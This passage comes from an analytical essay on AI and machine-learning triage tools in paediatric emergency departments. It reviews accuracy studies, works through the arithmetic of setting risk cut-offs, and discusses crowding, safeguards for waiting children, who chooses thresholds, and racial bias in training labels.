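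The patients were also unusually easy cases. The study excluded children who came by ambulance or with injuries, and most of the rest had a cough, a fever or a sore throat. Their average oxygen saturation was 99%. The department sees 250 to 300 patients a day, so 1,505 in a month is less than a fifth of its usual number. It is unknown whether the models would do as well with the rest.

Another difficulty is that Aygun and colleagues, as they acknowledge, never measured how often two of their paediatricians would have assigned the same child the same level. A model that matched one paediatrician in 76% of cases would be about as good as a colleague if two paediatricians agreed only 80% of the time, but disappointing if they agreed 95% of the time.

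Nurses recognised 59.5% of the urgent children who had a chronic illness (22 of 37) and 28.3% of the other urgent children (26 of 92). Aygun and colleagues conclude from this that software should support nurses and not replace them. That may be right, but 59.5% is still well below the 82.9% that ChatGPT achieved across all the urgent children, so that figure alone is weak support for the conclusion. The difference between the two groups does suggest that nurses treat a known diagnosis as a warning sign and may be too easily reassured when there isn't one.

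### Models that learn from the nurse

A hospital can also train a model on its own triage records. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, did this with 74,170 visits to a children's emergency department in Seoul. They adapted a small language model to read the whole triage record, including the nurse's written notes, and compared it with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, trained on the structured entries alone. They tested both models on 14,832 visits that neither had seen. Half of these patients were younger than about four and a half years, and fewer than 1% were adults.

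XGBoost, the simpler method, did better than the language model on most measures. It gave the same level as the nurse in 69.4% of visits, compared with 58.6% for the language model. Of the 251 patients nurses had placed at level 1, XGBoost also placed 131 (52.2%) there, and the language model 96 (38.2%).

The language model's misses were usually small. Each method assigned level 4 or 5 to only four of the 251. Among the 1,418 patients at level 2, the language model assigned level 4 or 5 to 93 and XGBoost to 139. Lee and colleagues had designed the training to penalise undertriage more heavily than overtriage, which shows in the language model's higher overtriage rate, 26.6% of all patients against 14.5% for XGBoost.

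Some of these measures make the language model look better than it is. It came within one level of the nurse in 97% of visits, but assigning every child level 3 would have done so in 93%. The study's main safety measure counts as serious misses only patients at levels 1 and 2 whom the model placed at level 4 or 5. It leaves out level 2 children whom the model placed at level 3, although that mistake is the most likely to turn prompt care into a long wait.

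Lee and colleagues looked individually at the four level 1 patients whom the language model put at level 4. Three were toddlers with vomiting, poor feeding or a cut foot, and their recorded temperature, oxygen saturation and blood pressure were stable. Level 1 is an odd rating for a toddler with a cut foot. Perhaps the nurse saw something that wasn't recorded, such as that the child was pale and limp, or perhaps the nurse chose the wrong level. We can't tell which from the study, because Lee and colleagues took the nurse's level as the right answer. A model that corrected a nurse's mistake would be scored as wrong, so a test of this design can show how closely software matches nurses' ratings but can't show that it is better than they are.

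### Predicting admission and sepsis

Much of the paediatric research avoids this problem by predicting an event, usually admission, instead of a triage level. Pérez, Galindo Osorio and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning to predict hospital admission at triage in paediatric emergency care*, reviewed ten such studies from six countries. The pooled sensitivity was 0.75. The pooled specificity was 0.79, meaning that the models correctly left unflagged about 79% of the children who went home.

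In a department that admits 50 of every 1,000 children, a model with those figures would flag about 38 of the 50, along with about 200 children who go home. Roughly one flagged child in six would be admitted. The flags could help a hospital plan its beds, but a child who needs a bed may lose very little by waiting for a doctor, as in the example of the broken forearm.

The pooled figures are also less reliable than they appear. Pérez and colleagues rated six of the ten studies at high risk of bias. I², the usual measure of inconsistency between studies, reached 100%, which means that chance explains almost none of the variation in results. An average of such different results is a poor guide to what a particular hospital should expect. The pooling also drew on 19 models from only seven of the studies, so it counted several models built on the same children as separate results.

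At least seven of the ten studies gave their models the triage level that a nurse had already assigned. One of these models had the best result, an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen child with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen child without it, so chance would give 0.5. The model's main predictors were the nurse's triage level, capillary refill time and past intravenous medication. Because it relies on the nurse's judgement, its accuracy is not evidence that a department could do without that judgement. Another model used the time until the child's first medicine, which nobody can know at triage.

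Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a study in which more than 500 nurses at seven Mount Sinai hospitals in New York predicted at triage whether their patients would be admitted, and a model was given the same task. The medical reference service epocrates gives the results for 46,912 visits in September and October 2024. The nurses identified 64.8% of the patients whom doctors later admitted, and the model 70.8%. Overall, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%.

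Adding the nurse's prediction to the model's did not improve on the model alone, which is a good reason to check the common assumption that the two together must do better than either separately. But the result concerns admission, not urgency, and neither account gives the patients' ages. A nurse's impression of a limp, quiet baby may add more than her guess about whether a middle-aged man with chest pain will be admitted.

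Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is closer to what worries parents and nurses in the waiting room. The Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* describes a study by the emergency paediatrician Elizabeth Alpern and colleagues, published in *JAMA Pediatrics*. The study covered more than 1.6 million visits to five American health systems by children aged two months to 17 years. The researchers tried to predict which children who did not meet the criteria for sepsis in their first four hours would meet them within the next 48 hours. They trained their models on visits from 2016 to early 2020 and tested them on visits from 2021 and 2022, which is a harder test than holding back some visits from the same years.

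Alpern and colleagues' models had an AUC above 0.92, but when the researchers set them to catch most cases, only one in 45 to 68 flagged children went on to develop sepsis. Alpern says the models are meant to help a team reconsider a child who seems to be at low risk, for example by watching her longer before sending her home. The researchers do not consider them ready for use as stand-alone alerts. The nurse's triage level is again among the main predictors, so these models, too, would come after triage and could not replace it.

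Good results in one hospital may not carry over to another. ReachMD's *AI Driven Triage in Pediatric Emergency Departments* (2026) summarises a review of the paediatric research in which only two of eight models stayed well calibrated when researchers tested them on data from elsewhere. The AUC fell by 0.09 to 0.14 in babies under six months, and was 0.71 for mental health complaints compared with 0.88 for medical ones. A department that admits many young babies should therefore give little weight to an average over all ages. The review did not formally assess the quality of the studies, so these figures point to a possible problem but may not measure its size reliably.

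### What happened when nurses used a score

All the paediatric models above ran on past records or alongside normal care, so their output did not change which child a doctor saw first. The main evidence of what happens when nurses use a score comes from the American system described earlier. Taylor, Chmura and colleagues published the before-and-after study of its introduction in *NEJM AI* in 2025.

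*What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a press article about the study, reports that patients reached a treatment area sooner after the change. Nurses also gave an urgent level to more of the patients who later went to intensive care or died in hospital, even though they rated fewer patients urgent overall. Patients rated urgent who needed critical care reached it more than two hours sooner. The median stay for all patients fell from 311 minutes to 292. After adjusting for other differences, Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the software.

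These improvements are substantial, but the study can't establish that the software caused them. It had no comparison group, and the departments introduced the system while the pandemic was still affecting who came to hospital. Taylor and colleagues also mention seasonal trends as a possible source of error. They did not follow patients beyond the emergency department, so the study can't show whether anyone recovered better.

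The patients were probably mostly adults. The article gives no age range, but the three most common complaints were abdominal pain, chest pain and shortness of breath, whereas the children in Istanbul came with coughs, fevers and sore throats. The article also reports that after the change more older patients received urgent levels and more young people received the least urgent ones. That may well be correct among adults, whose risk rises steadily with age, but it does not make it safe to assume the same trend extends to babies.

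Several of the researchers stand to gain if hospitals buy the system. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, lists three of its authors as affiliated with the system's maker, Beckman Coulter. In the later economic study, Levin and Hinson declare that they and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to royalties from the technology, and Taylor declares research funding from the company. These ties make it more important for an independent team to repeat the study, preferably in children, though they don't make the results wrong.

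### Why agreement with the software need not cause accuracy

Taylor and colleagues also divided the nurses by how often they agreed with the recommendation. Nurses who agreed often generally did better than the software alone, while those who seldom agreed always did worse. The researchers warn against concluding that nurses should be told to accept the recommendation more often, because those who agreed often may simply have had "greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (the decision-support software).

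A small example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the software and two nurses each decide whether a patient is urgent or can wait. The software is right 80% of the time. Nurse X is right 90% of the time and nurse Y 60%, and neither of them ever looks at the screen. Suppose also that the mistakes are unrelated, so that a case which fools the software is no more likely than any other to fool the nurses. A nurse agrees with the software when both are right or both are wrong:

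- Nurse X: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% agreement
- Nurse Y: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% agreement

Nurse X agrees with the software more often than nurse Y does, and performs better than the software, while nurse Y performs worse than it. Taylor and colleagues found this pattern. The software doesn't influence anyone in this example, but two people who are usually right will usually agree because each case has only one right answer.

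Differences between patients could also produce the pattern. A nurse who mostly works nights may see more confusing cases than a colleague on the morning shift, and such cases could lead to both more disagreement and more mistakes.

The first group's success weakens the case for having nurses defer to the software. A nurse who accepts every recommendation will do exactly as well as the software. To beat it, she has to override it sometimes and be right more often than not when she does. The result therefore suggests that these nurses overrode the software well, though it can't show which cases they chose or why.

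A department could test whether the recommendation helps by hiding it on a random half of visits and comparing the same nurses' decisions with and without it. It could also ask nurses to enter a triage level before the recommendation appears. The department could then see when a nurse already agreed with the recommendation, when she changed her mind, and whether the changes were for the better.

### From the right level to a better outcome

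Suppose the Istanbul nurses had adopted all of ChatGPT's levels, putting 59 more of the urgent children in the top two. Those children would benefit only if a doctor saw them sooner and this changed their outcome. The study measured agreement with a paediatrician, so it doesn't show whether either would happen. A child with a mild asthma attack might move up to level 2, wait just as long because every room is full, and recover no faster.

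The evidence on waiting times is mixed. ReachMD reports one study in which patients reached a clinician 1.2 minutes sooner with AI triage. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.8 minutes sooner to 2.4 minutes later, so the software may have made no difference. In another study, the median wait for the most urgent patients fell from 24 minutes to 17. ReachMD doesn't name either study or give the patients' ages.

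The two findings may be compatible. A score does not add doctors, so moving one child up the queue moves others down. If the 1.2 minutes is an average over all patients, it could hide a real gain for the sickest and a small loss for everyone else, which is what good triage should produce, but there may also be no such difference. To detect the benefit of reordering, a study has to report waits separately for seriously ill patients and for the rest.

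There appears to be no randomised trial of an AI triage tool in children. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, found 27 eligible studies of digital triage but could extract figures for a model's accuracy from only two paediatric studies. They argue that a high AUC does not establish better outcomes for patients, and call for prospective studies at several hospitals before routine use.

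A rough calculation suggests that a paediatric trial could measure serious harm from waiting, but only if it were very large. The rarity of such harm is the usual excuse for the lack of a trial. Suppose delay seriously harms 1 child in 1,000 and a department hopes to halve that. A trial would need about 47,000 children in each group, or 94,000 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The Istanbul department sees roughly that many in a year. A trial would need more children if it randomised whole shifts or departments so that nurses did not have to switch back and forth. A network like Kaiser Permanente's, which recorded about 200,000 children's visits a year, could manage this, though it would be a large undertaking for one hospital. A trial could be smaller if it measured something more common, such as whether children with suspected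 sepsis received antibiotics within an hour.

### How much risk is acceptable when present practice is risky

Departments will have to decide about these tools before such a trial reports, and doing nothing also exposes children to risk. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* (Nord-Bronzyk et al., 2025) examines how much risk is reasonable in these circumstances, using the case of the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction, a machine-learning tool in Singapore that estimates arriving emergency patients' risk of death.

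The score had predicted well in two studies of past records, and the natural next step was a randomised trial. Its researchers decided that a trial would not be feasible because the tool works by influencing clinical judgement, which made a blinded comparison difficult. They considered introducing the tool and evaluating it continuously instead. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues defend that plan by weighing its risks and benefits and by appealing to the idea of a learning health system, in which a hospital continually studies its own care and uses the results to improve it.

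The triage tool may undertriage or overtriage, and staff may trust it too much or too little. Some false positives may also be impossible to identify. If a child whom the software flags receives early treatment and does well, there may be no way to tell whether the treatment saved her or she was never in danger.

The comparison with present practice is the most persuasive part of this position. It would be unreasonable to reject a tool for missing some seriously ill children if nurses working alone miss more. Suppose that, of the 20 seriously ill children among the invented 1,000, nurses alone would miss seven and the software would miss four. A department that refused the software because of those four would miss three more seriously ill children than if it had used it.

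The software may miss some children whom the nurses would have caught. Suppose the nurses miss seven children and the software misses four, two of whom the nurses would have caught. The software then helps five children and harms two. The parents of those two could fairly say that their child would have been safe under the old system. The department's best answer is that, before anyone arrived, every child had a lower chance of being missed with the software than without it, so introducing it was in each child's interest.

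That answer holds only if nobody could tell in advance which children would be harmed. If the two harmed children are both babies under six months, and earlier research had found that such models perform worse in young babies, the department can't claim that the change was in their interest. It imposed a known risk on them for the benefit of older children. So besides being an improvement overall, the tool should be at least as safe as the nurses for each group the department has reason to worry about. The department should not use it for any group where it is less safe.

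The argument also depends on a reliable undertriage rate for current practice. The rate was 7.4% in California and 34.5% in Istanbul, so the same tool could look dangerous against one baseline and like a large improvement against the other. A department should measure its own nurses and the software on the same children by the same standard. A fair comparison would also include other alternatives, such as repeating the vital signs of every child who waits more than an hour, which might catch some of the same cases at less risk.

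The researchers in Singapore may also have given up on randomisation too easily. A trial can be informative without blinding, which is difficult here because the nurse has to see the triage recommendation to use it. Several departments could introduce the software one after another in random order, each serving as a comparison until its turn came. Knowing which system they were using could affect how staff recorded triage levels, but it would have much less effect on how many children died or needed intensive care.

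A department can first run the software silently, calculating a score for every child without showing it to the nurses. Researchers then compare the scores with the nurses' triage levels and with what happened to the children. This can show whether the software misses fewer seriously ill children than the nurses do, and which ones it misses, without making any child wait longer. But a silent run doesn't test how nurses will respond to a recommendation, which Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues rightly treat as a risk in itself. A department that skips this step can't justify the risk to its patients by pointing out that triage was already risky.

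## Setting the cut-offs between urgent and able to wait

A department that has found a good enough risk score must still decide how high a child's risk has to be before she goes ahead of the others. The data alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on how bad it is to leave a seriously ill child waiting, compared with delaying everyone else for a child who turns out to be well.

### From two harms to one number

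Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to move a girl from level 3 to level 2. Call the probability that she is seriously ill *p*. If she is ill, moving her up has a benefit *B*, the harm of delay that she avoids. If she is well, moving her up has a cost *C*, the harm to the children who wait longer because of her. The move is worth making when the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost:

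*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *B* is 300 times *C*, the cut-off is 1/301, or about 0.33%. A child with a 1 in 300 chance of serious illness should be seen before children at lower risk, even though she is almost certainly not seriously ill.

The rule can also be used to work out the ratio a cut-off implies. A cut-off of 5% makes sense only if missing an ill child is 19 times as bad as flagging a well one (95 divided by 5), even if nobody in the department has considered that ratio. Staff don't always need to agree on the exact ratio. Among the 1,000 invented children, who score 0.5%, 5% or 20%, any ratio between 19 and 199 leads to the same 200 flags.

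Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply the same rule to suspected ovarian cancer. They estimate that 95 in 100 women with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15 in 100 whose cancer is detected, so detection prevents this outcome in 80 in 100. Unnecessary surgery seriously harms 5 in 100. The cut-off for surgery is therefore 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. A cut-off of 31% produces the fewest errors in their data, but using it means counting a needless operation and a missed cancer as equally bad, and it catches 88% of cancers instead of the 98% caught at 6%.

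All this assumes that the score is calibrated. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, point out that dividing every prediction by ten would leave the ranking of patients unchanged but turn a predicted risk of 40% into 4%. With such a score, a cut-off of 0.33% would leave children with a true risk as high as 3.3% waiting.

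Calibration is also hard to check at such low risks. Of 3,000 children who each have a 0.33% risk, about 10 on average will be seriously ill, but chance alone could easily make it 4 or 17. A department can therefore defend a cut-off of "somewhere below 1%" much more easily than one of exactly 0.33%.

### The price of finding seven more children

Gasparini and colleagues cite an early American study, *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Clinical Outcomes for Children During Emergency Department Triage* (Goto, Camargo and colleagues, 2019), which reports enough to work out the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. The study used survey records from 2007 to 2015 for patients aged 18 or under. In 163 visits (0.3%), the child went straight to intensive care or died in hospital. The researchers trained four models on 70% of the visits and compared their performance on the rest with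 that of the triage levels staff had recorded.

A neural network had a sensitivity of 0.78 for critical illness, compared with 0.54 for conventional triage, but its specificity was lower, at 0.83 against 0.91. Conventional triage was counted as flagging a child if it assigned level 1 or 2. Among 10,000 children, of whom 30 are critically ill, the network would flag about 23 of the 30 and conventional triage about 16. The network would also flag about 1,695 children who are not critically ill, compared with about 897 for conventional triage.

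| Per 10,000 children | Conventional triage | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Critically ill and flagged | 16 | 23 |
| Critically ill and missed | 14 | 7 |
| Flagged but not critically ill | about 900 | about 1,700 |

The network finds about seven more critically ill children and flags about 800 more who are not critically ill, or roughly 110 for each extra child found. Anyone who prefers the network at this setting must think a miss is at least 110 times as bad as a false flag. Another model, a gradient-boosted decision tree, had the same sensitivity but a reported specificity of 0.77, which would mean about 190 extra false flags for each extra child found. That specificity may be a misprint, because the paper also gives the tree's likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by the rate of false flags) as 4.73, which fits a specificity of about 0.83.

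Vickers and colleagues' measure of net benefit puts misses and false flags on one scale. It divides the number of false flags by the ratio of harms, which is how many times worse a miss is than a false flag, and subtracts the result from the number of ill children found. At a ratio of 300, conventional triage scores 13 and the network 18. At a ratio of 50, both scores are negative, and the network's is lower. Someone who favoured the lower ratio should run the network with a higher cut-off rather than reject it. Goto and colleagues report that all four models have a greater net benefit than conventional triage when the cut-off is set to suit the ratio.

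A negative score for conventional triage would absurdly imply that flagging nobody was better. This happens because the outcome is so narrow that even a child with a severe allergic reaction counts as a false flag if she recovers without intensive care. Nurses put such children at level 2 on purpose, whereas the network was trained only to predict intensive care and death. The nurses' 900 false flags therefore probably include a larger share of children who needed a doctor quickly than the network's do, and the true trade-off in switching to the network may be worse than 110 to 1.

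The gain is also uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with a test set with 41 critically ill children, of whom conventional triage flagged 22 and the network 32. The improvement therefore appears to amount to ten more children flagged. The confidence intervals for sensitivity overlap (0.39 to 0.69 for conventional triage and 0.63 to 0.90 for the network). If the true gain were half as large, each extra child found would come with about 220 false flags.

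### Cut-offs that nobody chose

Goto and colleagues used a statistical rule that picks the cut-off where sensitivity and specificity together come closest to a perfect score. They did not ask clinicians how many false flags they would accept. Such rules implicitly set a ratio between the harm of missing an urgent case and the harm of a false flag, although they look neutral.

Youden's index, the best-known statistical method for choosing a cut-off, maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this means counting a miss as equal to as many false alarms as there are well patients for each ill one. In Goto and colleagues' data, that would be about 320. In a hospital where 1% of children were critically ill, it would be 99, so a miss would count for less than a third as much simply because more of the patients were ill, which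 is hard to defend morally.

Goto and colleagues used a slightly different rule. On a smooth curve, the same reasoning gives a ratio of about 400 to 1 for the last children the network flags. This is well above 110 because 110 is an average over all the extra flags, and the last children flagged have the lowest risk. A ratio of 400 to 1 may be reasonable for a child who needs intensive care, but a clinician should have chosen it, or at least seen it.

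Zachariasse, Maconochie and colleagues (2021) stated their trade-off openly in *Improving the prioritization of children at the emergency department*. They studied 117,438 visits by children under 16 to five European departments, looking for vital signs worth adding to the Manchester Triage System. Because most departments can't see all their high-urgency patients at once, the researchers agreed that finding one more such child justified overtriaging at most nine others, which corresponds to a cut-off of 10%. When choosing limits for individual vital signs, they allowed up to 15 others.

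Under these limits, the researchers rejected heart rate as a sign of high urgency in children over the age of one, because every cut-off they tried flagged too many less urgent children. A heart rate of 160 alone would therefore still not make Hughes's two-year-old "very urgent". The changes they kept, mostly cut-offs for breathing rate, reduced undertriage by 200 patients in a test set of 30,357 and increased overtriage by 536.

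The limit of nine is far below the 110 implied by Goto and colleagues' figures, but the two concern different outcomes. The European team's high-urgency group made up 2.5% of children, about eight times the share who needed critical care in the American data, and an hour's delay presumably does less harm to the average child in the European group. Even so, a department could not adopt both ratios for the same children without contradicting itself.

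Another method starts by limiting missed cases. In *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis*, an emergency department study, researchers lowered a model's cut-off one percentage point at a time until the model missed a smaller share of infections than physicians did in every demographic group. They present this as an exercise, not a recommended policy. The method prevents a higher miss rate than physicians have, but it doesn't limit the number of false flags, which make other patients in a queue wait longer.

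### What happens when too many children are urgent

The formula treats *B* and *C* as fixed, but both depend on who else is waiting. Suppose a seriously ill girl arrives just after a rush of twelve children who are not seriously ill. One doctor is on duty and spends 20 minutes with each child. Flagged children go first, in order of arrival. If nobody flags the girl, she waits four hours.

| Share of the twelve flagged | Flagged children ahead of her | Her wait if flagged | Time the flag saves her |
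|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (conventional triage) | 1 | 20 minutes | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| 17% (neural network) | 2 | 40 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 50% | 6 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 100% | 12 | 4 hours | none |

The first two rows use the shares of patients that the two methods flagged in Goto and colleagues' data. Each false flag adds 20 minutes to the girl's wait, and if everyone is flagged as urgent, the queue returns to order of arrival. Lowering the cut-off makes staff more likely to flag her but reduces the time the flag saves her. Zachariasse and colleagues also warn that giving too many patients high priority may delay the truly urgent.

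Crowding does not always justify a higher cut-off. Wynants and colleagues note that false positives may do more harm where waiting lists for specialist care are long, because they delay patients who need treatment. In an emergency department, however, crowding also makes a miss more harmful. A girl whom the software wrongly places at level 4 sees the doctor at once if the waiting room is empty, but waits for hours if it is crowded. *B* and *C* both grow with the queue, so the cut-off should rise only if *C* grows faster, as it does when flagged children start to delay one another.

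Crowding can worsen even when fewer patients come. *Emergency Department Overcrowding Despite Lower Post-Pandemic Volumes* compares visits by patients aged 14 and over to four Italian departments in 2019 and 2024. Visits fell by 5.5%, yet the average time to see a doctor rose from 51 to 58 minutes and 17.1% more patients left without being seen. If a hospital never reviews its cut-off, the same score may have quite different consequences a few years later.

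### What undertriage and long waits cost

Berkowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays in treatment and disposition attributable to undertriage*, tried to measure how long care is delayed when a nurse rates a child's urgency too low. They identified 7,245 patients under 22 whom nurses had placed at level 4 or 5 but who went on to need a nebuliser, oxygen, an intravenous line or admission. They compared these patients with level 3 patients who had the same treatment and outcome and arrived at about the same time.

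Doctors ordered nebulisers, intravenous lines and admission later for the undertriaged patients. Oxygen was not delayed, possibly because staff respond to a low reading on the monitor whatever the triage level. The undertriaged patients also had 3.74 times the odds of returning within 14 days and needing admission or emergency treatment.

That last figure is worrying but difficult to interpret. A low triage level may lead a doctor to take a child's illness less seriously and send her home too soon, in which case undertriage would do harm well beyond the longer wait. But the two groups may also have differed in ways the matching missed. A child who looks well enough for level 4 and then needs a drip may be at an earlier stage of her illness, and so would come back whatever level the nurse had chosen. The comparison is also between level 3 and the levels below it, so it doesn't give a value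 of *B* for the more dangerous boundary between levels 2 and 3.

Kappy, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Strategy to Predict the Number of High-Acuity Children*, examined 512,616 visits to a Washington children's hospital between 2018 and 2024. In 5.0% of visits, the family left before a clinician saw the child. These included 5,562 children at levels 1 to 3, whom the researchers call high-acuity.

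None of the 5,562 was at level 1, 259 were at level 2, and the other 5,303, about two a day, were at level 3. Those numbers work out to 0.4% of children at level 2 leaving unseen, compared with 3.1% at level 3. Some of this difference must arise because parents are less likely to leave with a child who looks very ill. Waiting time probably explains much of the rest, since Kappy and colleagues cite earlier findings that crowding and long waits most strongly influence a family's decision to leave.

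Level 3 is partly based on expected workload, so many of the 5,303 were probably not in danger. Kappy and colleagues did not follow them up, but they cite other studies in which some patients who left later needed a hospital bed or intensive care. If even a few children who leave need such care, the harm of waiting rises sharply when a parent gives up and takes the child home, rather than steadily by the hour.

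Every false flag pushes level 3 children further back in the queue, so some of the harm from their longer wait belongs in *C*. Goto and colleagues excluded 1,138 visits in which the patient left before being seen or against medical advice, so their data can't show this harm.

### Protecting the children at the back

Since any cut-off will miss some children, a department also needs safeguards for those it asks to wait. The simplest is a maximum wait for each triage level. *Improving the Manchester Triage System for Pediatric Emergency Care* lists the Manchester system's limits as immediate evaluation for the top level, ten minutes for very urgent patients, one hour for urgent, two hours for standard and four hours for non-urgent. A limit gives parents something definite to hold staff to. But it does not make more doctors available, and once several children have passed their limits, it does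 not establish which of them to see first. A strict limit can even do harm if it leads staff to see a child with a sore throat who has waited 1 hour 58 minutes ahead of a sicker child who has waited only 30 minutes.

Letting priority grow with waiting time avoids the sudden jump. Suppose a level 3 child gains one point for each minute of waiting and a level 2 child gains four. A level 3 child who has waited two hours has 120 points, so a level 2 child who arrives then needs 40 minutes to catch up. That is far too long for a child who should see a doctor within ten minutes. Points are therefore suitable only for ordering children who can safely wait, where they stop a stream of new arrivals from holding one child back all evening.

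Scheduled reassessment can detect a child who is getting worse, which neither safeguard does. A nurse repeats the vital signs, asks the parent what has changed and runs the score again. A girl who scored 0.2% at seven o'clock may score 3% at eight. But checking 20 waiting children every hour, at five minutes each, takes 100 minutes of nursing time, which is more than one nurse can do.

The cut-off formula also applies to rechecks. A recheck takes five minutes of a nurse's time and does not delay anyone's turn with the doctor, so its *C* is much smaller than that of moving a child up. The cut-off for rechecking should therefore be much lower than the cut-off for level 2. A department that moves children up at 1% might recheck those above 0.2% every half-hour and the rest less often. Spare staff should be assigned to reassessment before the other two safeguards, since it is the only one that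 could have caught Hughes's patient before she collapsed.

Kappy and colleagues propose shortening the queue instead of reordering it. Their models predict the shifts in which two or more high-acuity children will leave unseen, so that managers can call in extra staff. For the period from noon to eight in the evening, one model identified 64% of such shifts, and 71% of its alerts were correct. The researchers have not yet tested whether calling in staff on these alerts keeps families from leaving. A false alarm means paying a clinician to come in unnecessarily on an evening off, which is much easier to justify than making another child wait.

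### Who may choose the number

In many departments the vendor will already have chosen the cut-offs. Levin and colleagues fit their system's cut-offs to each hospital's existing spread of triage levels. This makes the software easier to introduce, but it means that the hospital's past habits determine how heavily a missed urgent case is weighted. The 15% cut-off for level 1 in one version makes sense if failing to put a critically ill patient at level 1 is about six times as bad as putting another patient there needlessly. A hospital that buys the product should ask for that ratio in writing, because the vendor knows how its model performs but has no authority to decide which children wait.

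Clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto choose the cut-offs for the hospital's own prediction models. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the clinical team first sees how many alerts each possible cut-off would produce, how many of those would be correct and how many patients the cut-off would miss. In one hypothetical example with 930 patients over ten months, a high cut-off gives 72 alerts and misses 166 of the 205 patients who have the outcome, while a lower one gives 494 alerts and misses 51. If the team can't respond to the lower cut-off's 49 or so alerts a month, the hospital suggests another cut-off.

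A triage department could copy the Toronto procedure, although the procedure is not about triage. Its weakness is that a team may pick the high cut-off because it has too few nurses, and this can be mistaken for a judgement that the extra misses are acceptable. The team should record both the cut-off it thinks right and the one it has the staff to manage, so that the hospital's managers can see the difference and answer for it.

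Patients also have a claim to be heard. Wynants and colleagues write that physicians' judgements of outcomes tend to differ from patients' and that the patients' views "ultimately matter more". In Vickers and colleagues' main example, a possible prostate biopsy, the doctor can set the cut-off to suit each man, because the same man would suffer from either a missed cancer or a needless biopsy. In a queue, the two harms fall on different people. A mother who could choose her own child's cut-off would sensibly choose zero, since other families would bear the longer wait. The cut-off therefore has to be a common choice rather than a matter of individual preference.

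Parents could still help make that choice for everyone. Gasparini and colleagues want children and caregivers to help design these systems, but they cite a review of 40 studies of language models in paediatrics, none of which involved parents, caregivers or patients. A hospital could ask a panel of parents, in plain terms, how many well children should be seen before their own so that staff find one more child who needs intensive care, and tell them how many minutes that would add to a typical wait. Clinicians would supply the medical facts, and the hospital, which controls the staffing and can be held to account, would approve and publish the final number.

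### Whether the cut-off may move on a crowded night

Suppose the invented department raises its cut-off for level 2 from 5% to 20% on a busy Friday. For every 1,000 children, it now flags 40 instead of 200. This avoids 152 false flags but sends eight more seriously ill children to the waiting room. The change avoids 19 false flags for each additional miss, so it is justified only if crowding has made a miss less than 19 times as harmful as a false flag. The department would need evidence for this, since crowding makes both misses and false flags more harmful.

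Another objection to changing the cut-offs when the department is crowded is that it is unfair, because two children with the same fever and the same score would get different levels if one fell ill on a busier day. Supporters reply that a child's place in the queue has always depended on who else is there, and that ignoring this does not get her seen sooner. This is a sound reply about the order in which doctors see children, but staff also use the triage level to judge how dangerous a child's condition may be and how closely to watch her. If her level drops because the department is full, she will be recorded as less urgent, and the hospital's figures will not show the shortage.

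It is better to keep the cut-off for level 2 fixed and change what the department does for the children above it. On a crowded night, the department can call in more staff, and a senior clinician can quickly reassess flagged children to decide who goes first. If the hospital allows a higher cut-off, it should set the value and the conditions for using it in advance, rather than leave them to a busy triage nurse. Children whose scores fall between the ordinary and the crowded cut-off should be rechecked most often, because on any other night they would already be with a doctor.

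## Checking which children are made to wait too long

Any cut-off leaves some seriously ill children in the waiting room. A department that knows only how many of them it misses can't tell whether most are babies or have parents who speak little English.

### How unequal triage enters a model

A triage model learns from the triage levels in its training data, which may already be unequal. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (Coggan, Bischops and colleagues, 2025) examined 339,400 visits to a Boston children's emergency department. After matching visits by Black and White children on complaint, first vital signs, insurance and other factors, it found that Black children had 0.70 times the odds of White children of being placed at level 2. A model trained on those levels could repeat the difference even without race as an input, because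 a family's language or postcode can act as a proxy for race.

Training on admissions instead doesn't remove the problem. Doctors in Boston admitted 25.5% of White children, 12.5% of Black children and 12.2% of Hispanic children. Differences in illness, distance from the hospital and other recorded circumstances explain much of that gap. After the fullest matching, the odds of admission were still only 0.77 times as high for Black children and 0.80 times as high for Hispanic children as for White children. If a White child with certain symptoms has a 25% chance of admission, a similar Black child has about a 20% chance at an odds ratio of 0.77. A model that learned both figures would predict admission correctly and rank the Black child lower.

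Admission rates are also a poor check on nurses' triage decisions. Among children triaged to level 2, Black children had lower odds of admission than White children (odds ratio 0.86). If nurses had required stronger signs of illness before assigning Black children to level 2, those children should have been sicker and admitted more often. Perhaps nurses assigned Black children to level 2 more readily, or perhaps doctors were also slower to admit them. Admission records can't distinguish between these explanations because they show only the doctors' decisions. A department that relied on these records might conclude that its nurses overtriage Black children even if they undertriage them.

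The gaps were especially wide among children with normal vital signs, for whom staff have to rely most on judgement. This could be because White children more often get the benefit of the doubt, or because of real differences in how ill the children looked, which nobody recorded.

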